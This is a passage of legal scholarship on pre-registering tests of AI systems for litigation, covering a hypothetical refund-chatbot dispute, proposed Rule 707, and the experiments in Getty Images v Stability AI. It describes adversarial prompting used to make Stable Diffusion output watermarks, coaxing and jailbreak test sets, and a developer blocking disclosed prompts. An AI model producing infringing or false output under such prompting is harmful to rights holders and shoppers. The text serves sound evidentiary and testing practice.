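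### Pilots, stages and ranges of specifications

Researchers have to try out prompts to write good ones. A pilot test, an exploratory run whose results do not count as the main result, shows whether the chatbot understands the questions and whether the scoring rule works on its replies. Vaccaro's template therefore has a pilot history section where researchers disclose how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts before settling on one is not necessarily wrong, but readers need to know about the other fourteen because the researcher may have chosen the last one for producing the expected pattern. In a lawsuit, the testifying expert can disclose only the pilots she knows about, and a consultant may have run others without her knowledge.

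Sometimes the main test has to depend on the pilot. Vaccaro allows staged plans, in which the researcher fixes the rule for the next stage before seeing the results of the current one. In her example, the researchers add 500 tokens (word fragments) of context if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, and switch to harder questions from a reserve set if it is above 90%. The customers' expert might write that she will double the number of conversations if the pilot finds misstatements in fewer than 2% of conversations, counting both conditions together. Her rule should use this overall rate and ignore the difference between the conditions, because otherwise she could keep adjusting the test until the difference appeared.

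A plan can also cover a range of specifications. The researcher lists every model, wording and setting in advance, commits to a rule for combining the results, and reports all of them. Vaccaro mentions three approaches: a specification curve, which shows all the results in order of size; a single statistical model that pools them; and a worst-case summary. She considers results from three models, named in advance and reported in full, far stronger evidence than three successes picked from six.

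How the results are combined matters as much as the range of conditions tested. Suppose the customers' expert tests four wordings at three temperatures, with new conversations for each of the twelve combinations. If she may claim an effect when any one of the twelve results is significant at the 5% level, her chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If she may claim one only when all twelve are significant, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, she will succeed 7% of the time (0.8¹²). Averaging the difference over all twelve avoids both problems, but it could hide an effect that occurs with only one wording. Her plan should therefore make the average the primary outcome and require her to report the twelve separate results beside it.

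### Bavli's version for expert witnesses

Vaccaro wrote for scientists who want to publish. Bavli designed his framework for legal scholars and expert witnesses too, and it puts the burden of proof on the person who ran the study. The framework has four steps: design, analyse, scrutinise and substantiate. The expert writes down the method before seeing any outcome data, and preferably before having access to them. She then analyses the data as planned and explains any departure from the plan.

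After the results are in, the expert reruns the analysis with reasonable alternatives, such as a different cut-off for outliers, and reports whether the result changes. Bavli chose the word "scrutinise" over "validate" for this step because he wants experts to look for weaknesses. A result that changes under another sensible method may still be right, but the expert has to explain the change. Unlike a plan alone, this step can reveal that one side picked a question because it gives a favourable answer.

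To substantiate her work, the expert states in her report how far she followed the other steps and gives evidence of this, such as a dated plan and a record of when she first had access to the data. Bavli accepts weaker proof where stronger proof was impossible, but he is stricter about experiments because the experimenter controls when the data are created. Tests of a chatbot are experiments, so an expert has little excuse for running one without a dated plan.

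The retailer's saved conversations with real shoppers exist before anyone writes a plan, so Bavli borrows a method from machine learning. Someone draws a small random sample from the records, perhaps 250 or 500 out of 5,000, and the expert explores it freely. She then finalizes her plan and applies it to the rest. The retailer could hand over the sample first and the remaining conversations after the customers had filed their plan, or a neutral third party could hold the remaining conversations until then. Neither arrangement restrains the retailer, which has had all the records from the start.

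Bavli thinks both sides have good reason to adopt the framework. A party commits to a method but not to using the result, so it can still keep an unfavourable study out of the trial. If only one side follows the framework, he argues, jurors may believe only that side's expert. But jurors would have to understand why following the framework matters, and elsewhere in the article he doubts that they understand data fishing. His argument is more convincing when a judge decides the case without a jury.

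### Dating the plan and recording departures

Scientists usually date their plans by uploading them to a public registry such as OSF Registries, which records the time and preserves the text. Bavli also suggests SSRN, an online archive of working papers, or an email to a small committee of colleagues. Litigants can do better by filing the plan on the court's docket, where the clerk dates every filing. A party that doesn't want its opponent to read the plan can ask to file it under seal. It can also file a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the document. Nobody can reconstruct the plan from the string, but changing a single comma in the plan produces a different string, so the court can later confirm that the plan is the original.

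A party could file five sealed plans, run all five tests and open only the plan whose test favoured its case. To prevent this, the court should number the plans and require any party that relies on one to open all the others it filed.

A date proves that the expert wrote the plan before filing the results, but the expert could already have run tests by then. In a drug trial, patients and hospital records would reveal an early start. An AI test can take an afternoon and leave no record except entries in the provider's logs. For this reason, Vaccaro's template includes a statement that data collection has not begun, and she encourages researchers to archive every input and output. She admits that the statement cannot guarantee compliance. In science, a false statement does some harm to the researcher's reputation, whereas an expert who falsely swears to it in court risks prosecution for perjury.

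An expert is sometimes right to depart from the plan, for example when the provider withdraws the model halfway through or the scoring rule contains a mistake. Vaccaro accepts changes that the researcher discloses and justifies. The psychologist Daniël Lakens, whose work Maziarz reviews, goes further and argues that a departure can make a study's conclusion more valid. Another psychologist, Mark Rubin, replies that a plan helps readers judge how severe a test was only if departures are not allowed. For a court, timing seems more important than this disagreement. A change that the expert makes and dates before seeing any results is harmless in most cases. If she makes it afterwards, she should report the results with and without the change, so that the judge can see whether it affected the answer.

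### What happened when scientists registered their plans

Psychologists turned to pre-registration after a large collaboration repeated a set of published experiments in 2015 and got much weaker results. Vaccaro reports that 97% of the original studies had found a significant effect, but only 36% of the repetitions did, and their effects were about half as large. Medicine had started earlier. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries.

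Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Once registration required researchers to name their primary outcome in advance, they could no longer promote whichever outcome had improved. But other things changed over the same decades, such as better ordinary treatment, which left new drugs less room to help. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither placebo controls nor industry money explained the drop, but a comparison of two periods cannot isolate the effect of registration.

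A stricter form of pre-registration is the Registered Report, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before the data exist, whatever the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Many of the Registered Reports repeated earlier studies, perhaps because researchers doubted the original findings, but even among the 30 that tested something new, only half found support. Researchers may also save this format for risky ideas, so bias in ordinary papers probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The format also removes the reward for a positive result, which a plan filed by a litigant doesn't do.

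Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce P-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined registration and full analysis plans separately. They collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in leading economics journals and looked for an excess of results just past the threshold of significance, a typical sign that researchers tried different analyses until one gave a significant result. This excess was not meaningfully smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, but it was significantly smaller in trials with a complete analysis plan. Economists choose whether to write a full plan, and careful ones may be more likely to do so, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the finding makes sense, because a registry entry that gives only the topic and the treatment leaves researchers free to choose the analysis later.

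Researchers also depart from their plans without telling anyone. Claesen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Dream to Reality*, checked 27 studies that had earned a journal's badge for pre-registration. Only two had followed their plans completely, and only one of the others disclosed every departure. Maziarz reports that van den Akker and colleagues found that about half of pre-registered psychology studies failed to report all the hypotheses in their plans. Some of this is unintentional, because researchers can't register a choice they don't know they are making. Van Drimmelen and colleagues observed medical researchers running a registered trial in the Netherlands and saw them make some decisions without noticing that there was an alternative.

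Maziarz concludes that pre-registration makes selective reporting harder, and that how much harder depends on how strict the plan is and how one measures the effect. The studies of departures from registered plans suggest that, for pre-registration to work, someone also has to compare the plan with the report. Journals often left this to readers, who seldom did it. In a lawsuit, the other side's paid expert has a strong reason to compare them line by line.

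### How a court could give a plan force

A judge could require plans at the start of the case, though such plans would be new to most judges. Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets federal judges hold early conferences, limit expert testimony and adopt special procedures for difficult cases. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* advises lawyers in one Virginia district to raise questions of AI reliability and discovery at these conferences and at the parties' planning meeting beforehand. In the chatbot dispute, a case-management order might require each testifying expert to file a plan and a pilot history before the main test, and give the other side two weeks to object. It might also require any party that offers a test to disclose the results of every plan it filed. If a party disobeyed, the judge could bar the evidence.

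Without such an order, the opponent can ask the judge to exclude the test under Rule 702. Bavli would let courts admit some studies that lack a strict plan, but he thinks they should at least confirm that the expert designed the study before analysing the data and checked how sensitive the results were.

Courts have disagreed about how strict to be with experts who may have fitted their analyses to the results. In 2018 an Ohio federal judge rejected an expert's choice of date for a study of share prices because "you are supposed to hypothesize and then see your results". A Texas court had excluded a similar study in 2004, after finding that the expert seemed to have picked the days to support his hypothesis. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works*, an age discrimination case, the trial judge excluded an expert's comparison of several age groups as "data-snooping, plain and simple", because the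 expert had not corrected for the number of comparisons. But in 2017 a federal appeals court held that this standard was too strict.

After *Karlo*, a court will probably not exclude a test merely because it had no plan. An undisclosed departure from a plan is a stronger ground for exclusion, because Rule 702 requires the expert's opinion to reflect a reliable application of the method, and the plan is written evidence of what the method was. An expert who ignored a court order to file a plan would be in an even worse position.

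The mildest consequence is reduced weight. A judge who decides the case alone can give less credit to a test without a plan and explain why in the judgment. With a jury, the opponent has to make the point in cross-examination. Bavli notes that jurors may not follow the argument, or may suspect that a party complaining about statistics has nothing better to say. Reduced weight is reasonable where nobody asked for a plan and the expert discloses her attempts. If she broke an order or concealed a change, exclusion is the better response, because a jury can't tell how much to discount a test when it hasn't seen all the results.

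### Proposed Rule 707

Draft Rule 707 covers AI output that a party offers without an expert. It is the most prominent attempt to write an American evidence rule for AI, but it has stalled. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the evidence committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to seek public comment, with the Justice Department opposed, and the comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Critics said the rule would cover routine evidence such as location data and would force poorer litigants to pay for technical experts.

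In May 2026 the committee revised the draft. The new version, which Furman sets out, adds a requirement to notify the other side. Even a party that presents AI output at trial without an expert would ordinarily need one beforehand to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the output, though the court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The committee agreed that this version would need a new round of public comment but decided to hear from technical experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

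The committee heard the experts in Boston on 15 October. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that they struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reports that by early November officials were gradually moving towards shelving the project.

Even if the rule took effect, it would not apply to most tests of an AI system. It covers AI output that a party offers in place of an expert's opinion and wants the court to believe, such as a program's finding that two paintings are by the same artist. The customers are instead trying to prove that the chatbot promised sixty days and that the promise was false. The expert who measures how often the chatbot makes such promises is already subject to Rule 702. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin takes a similar view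 of AI tools in general. In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he writes that experts must already show that the tools they rely on are reliable, and that the gap concerns other witnesses, such as a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

The draft could affect behavioural evidence in two situations. The first is automated scoring, where a language model marks 10,000 replies, an employee with no expertise reads out the total, and that AI-generated total serves as an expert opinion. The second is when a party wants to use an AI system's conclusions as evidence and has to prove that the system is reliable. In its draft note, the committee mentions validation tests with a low error rate as possible proof, but a party could be as selective with these as with any other tests. The committee also advises judges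 to ask whether the conditions of validation resembled those of the case, what records the system keeps, and whether independent evaluators have had access. None of this requires a test plan written before the results exist, so a court would have to ask for one separately.

### Objections to fixing a plan in advance

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), economists who use language models as stand-ins for people, see little benefit in pre-registering an AI experiment that costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro quotes them but concludes that the low cost is a reason to register, because money no longer limits how many versions of an experiment researchers can run. She compares AI experiments with reviews that combine published studies, because anyone can also redo such a review at almost no cost. Medical researchers now widely register these reviews in advance, since the choice of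 which studies to include can change the answer.

A better version of the objection is that anyone who distrusts a cheap test can repeat it. Vaccaro replies that a repetition confirms the reported result without revealing the versions that the researcher abandoned, and that busy reviewers rarely try alternatives. Her second point is weaker in a lawsuit, where the opponent has the money and the motive to try hundreds of alternatives. But the opponent will then report only those that help its side, which leaves the judge with two selected sets of results. Nobody can repeat the test at all if the provider has withdrawn the model.

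Vaccaro concedes that a dishonest researcher can also explore widely, register the version that worked and lie about the pilots, but she argues that a signed pilot history and complete logs make the lie riskier. Maziarz points out that researchers who know their field can often guess which design will favour them and register it honestly. He calls this "pre-hacking". For example, trials of the cancer drug trastuzumab that selected patients by a biological marker found large benefits, while a later trial that left out the patients most likely to respond found no significant benefit. Both results can be correct, but a sponsor who knew about the marker could choose the design likely to give the result it wanted.

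Maziarz is mainly concerned with fields in which many teams compete to publish something new. A lawsuit has only two sides, but each wants a particular answer. The customers' expert may know from experience that vague questions produce more errors, and register a vague question. The court will know exactly what she asked, but not how the AI would have answered a precise question. Pre-registration alone doesn't solve this problem. The opponent has to see the plan in time to demand the precise question as well, or the court has to require a range of questions.

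A related complaint is that any single plan is arbitrary. Maziarz cites a review by Holzmeister and colleagues of 19 social science studies, in which differences in research design changed the results about as much as differences in analysis, and far more than differences between the groups of people studied. Vaccaro accepts that one specification cannot establish how a system behaves in general, so she suggests registering a range of them. A party can still choose a range that suits it, but the range is visible, and the expert has to defend it before she knows which results fall inside.

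The last objection is that a bad plan binds everyone. Suppose the customers' expert writes a scoring rule that treats any answer other than thirty days as false, then discovers that some products carry a sixty-day guarantee. Following the plan would mean marking correct answers about those products as false. Vaccaro admits that researchers will sometimes have to report analyses they have come to think are poor, but thinks this is acceptable because they can add a better analysis and explain it. A court order makes the problem more serious, because an expert may fear that correcting a mistake will get her evidence excluded. The order should therefore allow corrections. If the expert has already seen the results, she should report them both with and without the correction.

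A pilot would catch many such mistakes, and the opponent would catch others if it saw the plan before the test was run. The retailer knows its own refund terms and would spot the faulty scoring rule. But it might stay silent and attack the finished test at trial. To discourage this, the judge could refuse to hear objections that a party could have raised earlier. Bavli suggests in a footnote that courts might sometimes go further and have the parties argue about the method first, then make both apply the resulting method to the same data.

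## Exchanging notices of experiments: Getty Images v Stability AI

English patent judges already make the parties set out their experimental methods before trial. A company attacking a patent may want to prove that anyone who follows an older published recipe will produce the patented compound. To rely on an experiment, it must first serve a notice of experiments, which states the facts it means to prove and how it did the experiment. In 2025 the High Court in London tried a case in which both sides had served such notices about the AI image generator Stable Diffusion.

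### What a notice must contain

The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 63A* requires the notice to state each fact the party wants to establish and give full particulars of the experiments. The other side has 21 days to say which facts it admits, and may ask to inspect a repetition of some or all of the experiments. If the other side does not admit a fact, the party that served the notice must apply to the court for permission and directions.

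The Patents Court (2026), the branch of the High Court that hears these cases, includes a specimen order in its guide. The order adds another round, in which a party may serve notice of experiments in reply, again with full particulars, and its opponent must again say what it admits. The court also tells parties in the guide to consider whether they need experiments.

In the chatbot case, the customers' notice might state that the chatbot misstated the refund terms in 6% of 1,000 conversations with the commission instruction and in 1% without it. The retailer could admit both figures and dispute only whether shoppers talk to the chatbot in that way. If it doubted the figures, it could ask to see the test repeated. According to DLA Piper's *Experimental evidence in patent litigation*, the opponent attends such a repetition with its lawyers and expert, and the side running the experiment often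 worries about it. This scrutiny guards against what the appeal judge Robin Jacob, as Mondaq (2018) recalls, called "litigation chemistry", meaning protocols that a party adjusts until they give the result it wants.

### The experiments before the experiment

A party usually gives notice of an experiment after it has its first results. *Disclosure relating to experiments* (Cordery and Mumby, 2017) explains that the party normally serves its finished results with the protocol and leaves out the "work-up", the preparatory runs that led to them. English law treats experiments for a lawsuit as privileged, so a party can keep them to itself until it relies on one (NIPC Law, *Patents Court Practice*, 2023). Before 2006, a team that needed many attempts to reproduce an old recipe could therefore sweep that difficulty "under the carpet", as Bristows' *The edges of Mayne Pharma explored* puts it.

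*Mayne Pharma v Debiopharm* (2006) changed this. The challenger claimed that an older document inevitably led to the patented result, and Mr Justice Pumfrey held that the challenger had waived privilege in the work-up by serving its notice. Failed runs matter to a claim of inevitability. In April 2017 another judge held that the principle covers work-up whatever the experiment is meant to prove. Later that year, in the same litigation, a deputy judge, Daniel Alexander, limited the principle. As Cordery and Mumby describe his ruling, disclosure of the work-up follows readily where a party claims an inevitable result or where the case depends on complete data. In other cases courts should be cautious, because it may be less clear that earlier material led to the experiment or that leaving it out is cherry-picking.

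Mellor (2026), in *Merck Sharp & Dohme (UK) Limited v Halozyme, Inc*, applied these principles in July 2026 to a dispute over an enzyme in an injectable cancer drug. Halozyme stated five facts in its notice and gave the protocol and results. It also disclosed the preliminary runs it had used to settle the method, and the results of two further experiments with comparable protocols that it was not relying on. It withheld experiments that used other methods. Merck asked for more disclosure because it suspected that Halozyme had tried and failed to use other comparison enzymes, but Mellor refused. Solicitors Journal's *Patents Court rejects MSD's bid for wider Mayne Pharma disclosure* reports that he judged the scope of the waiver by the specific experiment in the notice, not by the wider case on infringement.

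An expert who relied on a vague question to the retailer's chatbot would probably have to disclose earlier drafts of the question and any repeats with unfavourable results. If she also tested a precise question, those tests might count as a different experiment and she might not have to disclose them, even though the court most needs to compare the two. The retailer could reply that a claim about a rate always depends on complete data, which would make this one of the cases where Alexander thought disclosure was straightforward.

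Before it is served, a notice of experiments restrains a party less than pre-registration does, because the party needs no document dated before the results. It restrains the party more afterwards, because the opponent reads the protocol well before trial and can respond with its own experiments. Repeating an experiment in front of the opponent also works much like a pre-registered test, because the protocol is fixed before the new results come in. With a chatbot, repetition would cost little and would expose a lucky result, but it would not expose an expert who chose a question because they already knew how the chatbot would answer.

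### The watermark dispute

Getty Images licenses photographs and overlays them on its websites with a watermark, a grey band bearing the name Getty Images or iStock. Stability AI, an English company, develops and offers Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written prompt into an image. The model's training data included some of Getty's watermarked pictures, and some of its outputs carried recognisable, often distorted, copies of the watermark. Getty sued Stability AI in January 2023 for copyright and trade mark infringement, among other things.

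According to Smith (2025), who tried *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, Getty first had to show that each version of the model had probably generated, in the United Kingdom, at least one image with each watermark. Stability had not pleaded that a few such images would be too trivial to matter, so Getty did not have to prove how often they appeared. Stability argued that such images appeared only through the "wilful contrivance" of the user.

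Court orders had already settled some of the choices a tester could have varied. A July 2024 order, which the parties amended by consent in February 2025, limited the watermark issue to versions 1.1 to 1.4, 2.1 and XL 1.0 as downloads from Hugging Face, and version 1.6 through Stability's site, DreamStudio. Getty therefore did not have to test every sub-version by every route. Getty had also confirmed in 2023 that it would not rely on prompts containing its own trade marks.

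The practice direction's rules on experiments are in its part on patents and similar rights, while trade marks and copyright have a separate part, so the parties seem to have used the procedure under the court's orders. They exchanged notices on 23 December 2024 and replied on 24 January 2025. Stability gave notice of reply experiments on 5 March, and Getty responded on 18 March. The court gave both sides permission to rely on their experiments.

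### Four kinds of prompt

Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley and Getty's expert, carried out Getty's experiments with its solicitors. Emma Varty, one of the solicitors, chose most of the prompts. For the first set, she copied picture captions word for word from Getty's websites, picking them at random from those in Getty's American lawsuit. One, about Barack Obama reviewing troops with the French president, is more than fifty words long. Farid had ChatGPT reword captions to make the second set. For the third, Varty invented short prompts such as "Vector art spaceship", using the phrases "news photo" and "vector art" because she understood that they might make watermarks appear. For the fourth, she wrote prompts about real or imaginary events, loosely modelled on captions. In one, Fred Smith of "Brittingham Hotspur" celebrates a win over Arsenal.

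The table shows how many watermarked images Getty relied on from these main experiments.

| Version | Copied captions | Reworded captions | "News photo" | "Vector art" | Varty's other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.4 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 2.1 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| XL 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

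Only the three "vector art" images carried the iStock mark. The numbers are counts of successes, so they don't give a success rate for any version. For the last two versions, Getty made about 2,600 attempts with prompts designed to produce watermarks, and none succeeded.

Getty did get a very small number from these versions in additional experiments run for its copyright claim. XL 1.0 produced one, a picture of the actor Donald Glover, from a copied caption. Version 1.6 produced three, all pictures of the Gabba, a stadium in Brisbane. One came from a copied caption and one from a reworded caption. The prompt for the third ended with "Getty Images stock photo", which put it outside the case.

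### Contrived and ordinary prompts

Stability argued that nearly all of Getty's prompts were contrived, and that nobody had shown that a British user had ever typed anything like them. A contrived prompt is one that a tester designs to bring out a particular behaviour, rather than one that somebody would write for their own purposes. Varty agreed in cross-examination that she had been interested only in getting watermarks, and that she would have kept using a prompt that produced them even if the pictures were ugly or absurd. Stability's expert, the computer scientist Thomas Brox, called the experiments an "adversarial attack", but he did not mean this as a criticism, since he thought they were a valid way to prove that some prompts produce watermarks. Farid agreed that the experiments could not show how likely a watermark was.

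Getty answered that its prompts were realistic. Someone who wanted a picture like one of Getty's without paying for a licence might paste in the caption. Others might write something similar by accident, because captions describe real people and events. To show that people use captions, Getty produced 690 of the 470,000 prompts that customers had typed into its own AI image generator. In each of the 690, at least five words matched a caption.

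This evidence failed when Stability compared it with 10,000 prompts from real users of Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 and 1.6. Getty had agreed the protocol for that sample and chosen the three dates it came from. About 15 in every 10,000 prompts from Getty's own customers had matched captions. The Stable Diffusion sample contained one match, "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anyone might write. Smith concluded that Getty's customers and Stable Diffusion users behaved differently, and gave neither copied nor reworded captions any weight as evidence of ordinary use. She also rejected the prompts that Varty had modelled on captions, because they followed Getty's house style, including its date format, and she saw no evidence that real users wrote that way.

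She did accept the prompts with "vector art" and "news photo", although Varty had chosen these phrases because they might produce watermarks. The test was whether other people would use them, whatever Varty's reasons.

The evidence for this came from outside the experiments, from 26 watermarked images that Getty had collected. Real users had made them and in many cases posted them online. The full prompt was known for only eight of the images, and the version for only six. In August 2022 a user had asked for "vector art" of a factory and got the iStock watermark, which supported Varty's use of the phrase. Other prompts were as plain as "photo of two girls hugging", which produced a Getty watermark in version 2.1. The support for "news photo" is thinner, because Smith relied on a separate picture of Donald Trump behind bars that a user had made with version 1.5, which was not in dispute. But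 DreamStudio alone had more than 1.5 million users by October 2022, and it is hard to believe that no user in Britain ever typed those two words and got a watermark.

None of the 26 images could be traced to a British user either, but Smith saw no reason to think that the model worked differently in different countries. She found that at least one user in the United Kingdom had probably seen both watermarks in versions 1.2 to 1.4, and the Getty watermark in versions 2.0 and 2.1. She found no real-world evidence for XL and 1.6. The one user image that Getty attributed to XL dated from March 2023. That was a month before the first public release, and Stability's staff were then discussing how to remove watermarked pictures from the training data.

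Getty later won a narrow finding of trade mark infringement. Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI* reports that in December 2025 Smith refused Stability permission to appeal that finding but let Getty appeal on the copyright question of whether the model itself is an infringing copy. This question does not depend on the experiments. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty was due to argue the appeal in 2026.

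### Why 2,600 failures do not give a rate

Statisticians have a shortcut for tests in which nothing happens, the rule of three. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

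p ≈ 3/n

The bound for 2,600 attempts is about 0.12%, or one image in 870. This may not justify telling the court that the later models put a watermark on fewer than one image in 870.

The rule requires trials drawn at random from the population in question, and Getty's prompts were not a random sample of what users type. Both experts agreed that these prompts probably overstated how common watermarks were. That does not guarantee that the ordinary rate was lower, because a list of prompts that look risky can miss others that are risky for no visible reason. A user of version 2.1 who asked for a Japanese temple garden with blossom reported something like the Getty stamp on half the images, though the prompt had none of the features that Brox thought would make a watermark more likely.

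The attempts were probably not independent either. Images from one prompt tend to be similar, so a hundred pictures from a single caption provide little more evidence about other captions than one picture does. The 2,600 attempts were also split between two models, which leaves fewer for each. The four watermarked images from the additional experiments cannot be left out of the count just because they came from another part of the notice.

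Stability came closer to a random sample. It drew 1,000 prompts at random from a public collection of two million, all written by users of versions 1.1 to 1.4, and made 4,000 images with each of four versions. None had a watermark. If the four images from each prompt were independent, the upper bound on each version's watermark rate would be 3/4,000, or 0.075%. If the four were always alike, the effective sample size would be 1,000 and the bound would be 0.3%. Even a rate of 0.075% would allow about 180,000 watermarked images in a collection of 243 million, the number of DreamStudio images Stability had stored.

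Neither bound clearly applies to ordinary users, because both experts suspected that the collection over-represented artists, and Brox accepted that the test probably understated the problem. Version 1.4 was among the four models that produced no watermarks, yet Stability conceded that watermarks in the version 1 models were "non-trivial". A second Stability experiment, using 525 captions that customers had typed into Getty's image generator, also found no watermarks apart from one doubtful image. Smith thought Stability's experiments were of little use for estimating probabilities and did not let them displace the evidence from real users of version 2.

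### How blocked prompts helped to end a claim

Getty had also claimed that Stable Diffusion's outputs copied its photographs, and its evidence included example outputs and the prompts that produced them. Stability blocked those prompts. Getty then accepted that it had substantially obtained the relief it could have won, and dropped the claim shortly before closing submissions. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* notes that the exact terms are unknown and doubts that blocking a limited number of prompts was much of a victory.

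The doubt seems justified. Blocking one wording does not change the model, which may respond to a near variant in the same way. Stability also could not block prompts on copies that people had already downloaded. A notice of experiments gives a developer a precise list of what to block. The same risk arises when American lawyers have to hand over their prompts. If the developer blocks those prompts, repeating the experiment on the live system would fail, but this would not prove the first result wrong. Before anyone serves a notice about a hosted chatbot, the court should therefore order the operator to preserve the version under test, together with its filters.

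### What the exchange exposed and what it left open

Full particulars of the experiments let each side find the weak point in the other's work. Stability could compare Varty's prompts with Getty's captions one by one and question her about why she had written the prompts. Getty noticed that Stability had not explained how it knew that none of its 1,000 random prompts was a caption, and Smith declined to find that none was. By the end of the trial, the experts did not disagree in substance about what the experiments could prove. This was a better position than in *Tremblay*, where the lawyers' failed prompts stayed hidden.

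The parties had tested different things, and neither had measured how often ordinary users got watermarks. Under the rules, a party must state the fact that its experiment will prove, but that may not be the fact the court needs. The experiments in Getty's notice proved that watermarks were possible. Stability largely accepted this, and the parties argued at trial about what real users had seen. A judge who is asked for permission could raise this problem months before trial by requiring each side to explain what its prompts would show about ordinary use.

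Better evidence was available. In June 2024 Stability's lawyers disclosed that the 243 million DreamStudio images existed, but said they would take 472 hours to transfer and be very expensive to store. Getty decided not to ask for them. Smith pointed out that Getty could have analysed the images or just a sample of them, and held that it could not complain about the result. She reached the same conclusion about the 10,000 prompts, because Getty's lawyers had said they were of limited value but then agreed to them without proposing a larger sample.

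Getty could succeed in part because one probable event per version was enough. The customers in the chatbot case claim a difference between two rates, so they would need to know much more about what shoppers actually ask.

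## Agreeing on prompts and samples

In *Getty*, each side wrote its own prompts and attacked the other's at trial. The customers and the retailer could instead agree on the inputs before either runs the main test, but they first have to agree on what the inputs should measure.

### How often it happens and whether it can happen

The customers might want to know how often the chatbot gives ordinary shoppers false statements about refunds. The test prompts then have to resemble what shoppers type, in similar proportions, and the tester has to count every attempt. Or the customers might want to know whether anyone can get the chatbot to make a false statement at all. The tester can then pick the most promising prompts, however odd, and needs only one success.

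The music publishers in *Concord* had lyrics obtained by their own investigators. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that the court still dismissed claims in an early ruling, with permission to amend them, because the publishers had not shown that users had generated copies.

A set that mixes typical prompts with coaxing ones produces a meaningless percentage. Suppose the chatbot misstates the terms in 5 of 500 typical conversations and in 150 of 500 in which the tester coaxed it. The combined rate is 15.5%, which is not the rate for either ordinary shoppers or determined investigators. The parties should therefore agree on two sets and report the results separately. For the coaxing set, they need to agree on limits, such as the number of attempts, the length of each conversation and whether jailbreaks are allowed, but not on wording.

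### From a population to a list of prompts

For the first set, the parties start by defining the population, which is all the uses that the test should represent. It might be every conversation in 2025 in which a shopper asked the chatbot about returns. They have to settle the dates, the products, whether a conversation or a single message counts as one use, and what to do with tests by the retailer's own staff. The dates can matter a great deal because the system may change over time. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing books and news articles.

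If the retailer has kept its logs, a tester can draw shoppers' opening questions from them at random and put each one to the chatbot with and without the commission instruction. Later messages are harder to reuse, because the shopper wrote them in reply to an answer that the chatbot may not give again. Without logs, each side proposes perhaps 200 prompts and states where each came from, for example whether a customer emailed it or a lawyer made it up.

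Each side can then object to the other's proposals. Each could strike a few prompts without giving a reason, as American trial lawyers may do with potential jurors. They should have to give a reason for any further objection, for example that the prompt names a product the site never sold.

When the parties disagree about how common a type of question is, weighting the results by type works better than striking prompts. Suppose commission raises the misstatement rate by five percentage points for vague questions and not at all for precise ones. The average effect is then four points if 80% of the test prompts are vague, but one point if 20% are. If 40% of the real questions in the logs are vague, the weighted average is two points. The tester should also report the results for each type, so that a judge who doubts the weights can apply others.

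A computer then draws the test prompts at random from the final list. To keep either side from steering the draw, the parties can take its starting number from something neither controls, such as the next day's lottery result. They also have to decide who may see the drawn prompts before the test, since a retailer that knows them can prepare the chatbot for them.

Any remaining disagreements go to the judge, preferably as a short list with each side's wording. Magistrate Judge van Keulen settled one such disagreement in her *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (2025) for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The publishers and Anthropic had to choose searches that would find requests for 500 songs in six months of Claude records. They agreed on the searches for 183 songs whose titles contained common words, such as "With You", but not for the other 317. For those,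 the publishers wanted every record that contained both "lyrics" and the title, while Anthropic wanted only records where the two appeared within five words of each other. Van Keulen thought the publishers' search would find too much and Anthropic's might miss relevant records. She set the limit at twenty words, a compromise the publishers had offered at the hearing.

### Arguing about the method first

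Bavli suggests that the parties argue about the method first, and then both apply the chosen method to the same data. This would make agreement on prompts and samples compulsory. Two competent experts who apply the same method to the same data should get the same number. If they don't, one of them has made a mistake that the other can find. With a chatbot, "the same data" means one saved set of answers, because the answers from two runs of the same prompts will differ by chance.

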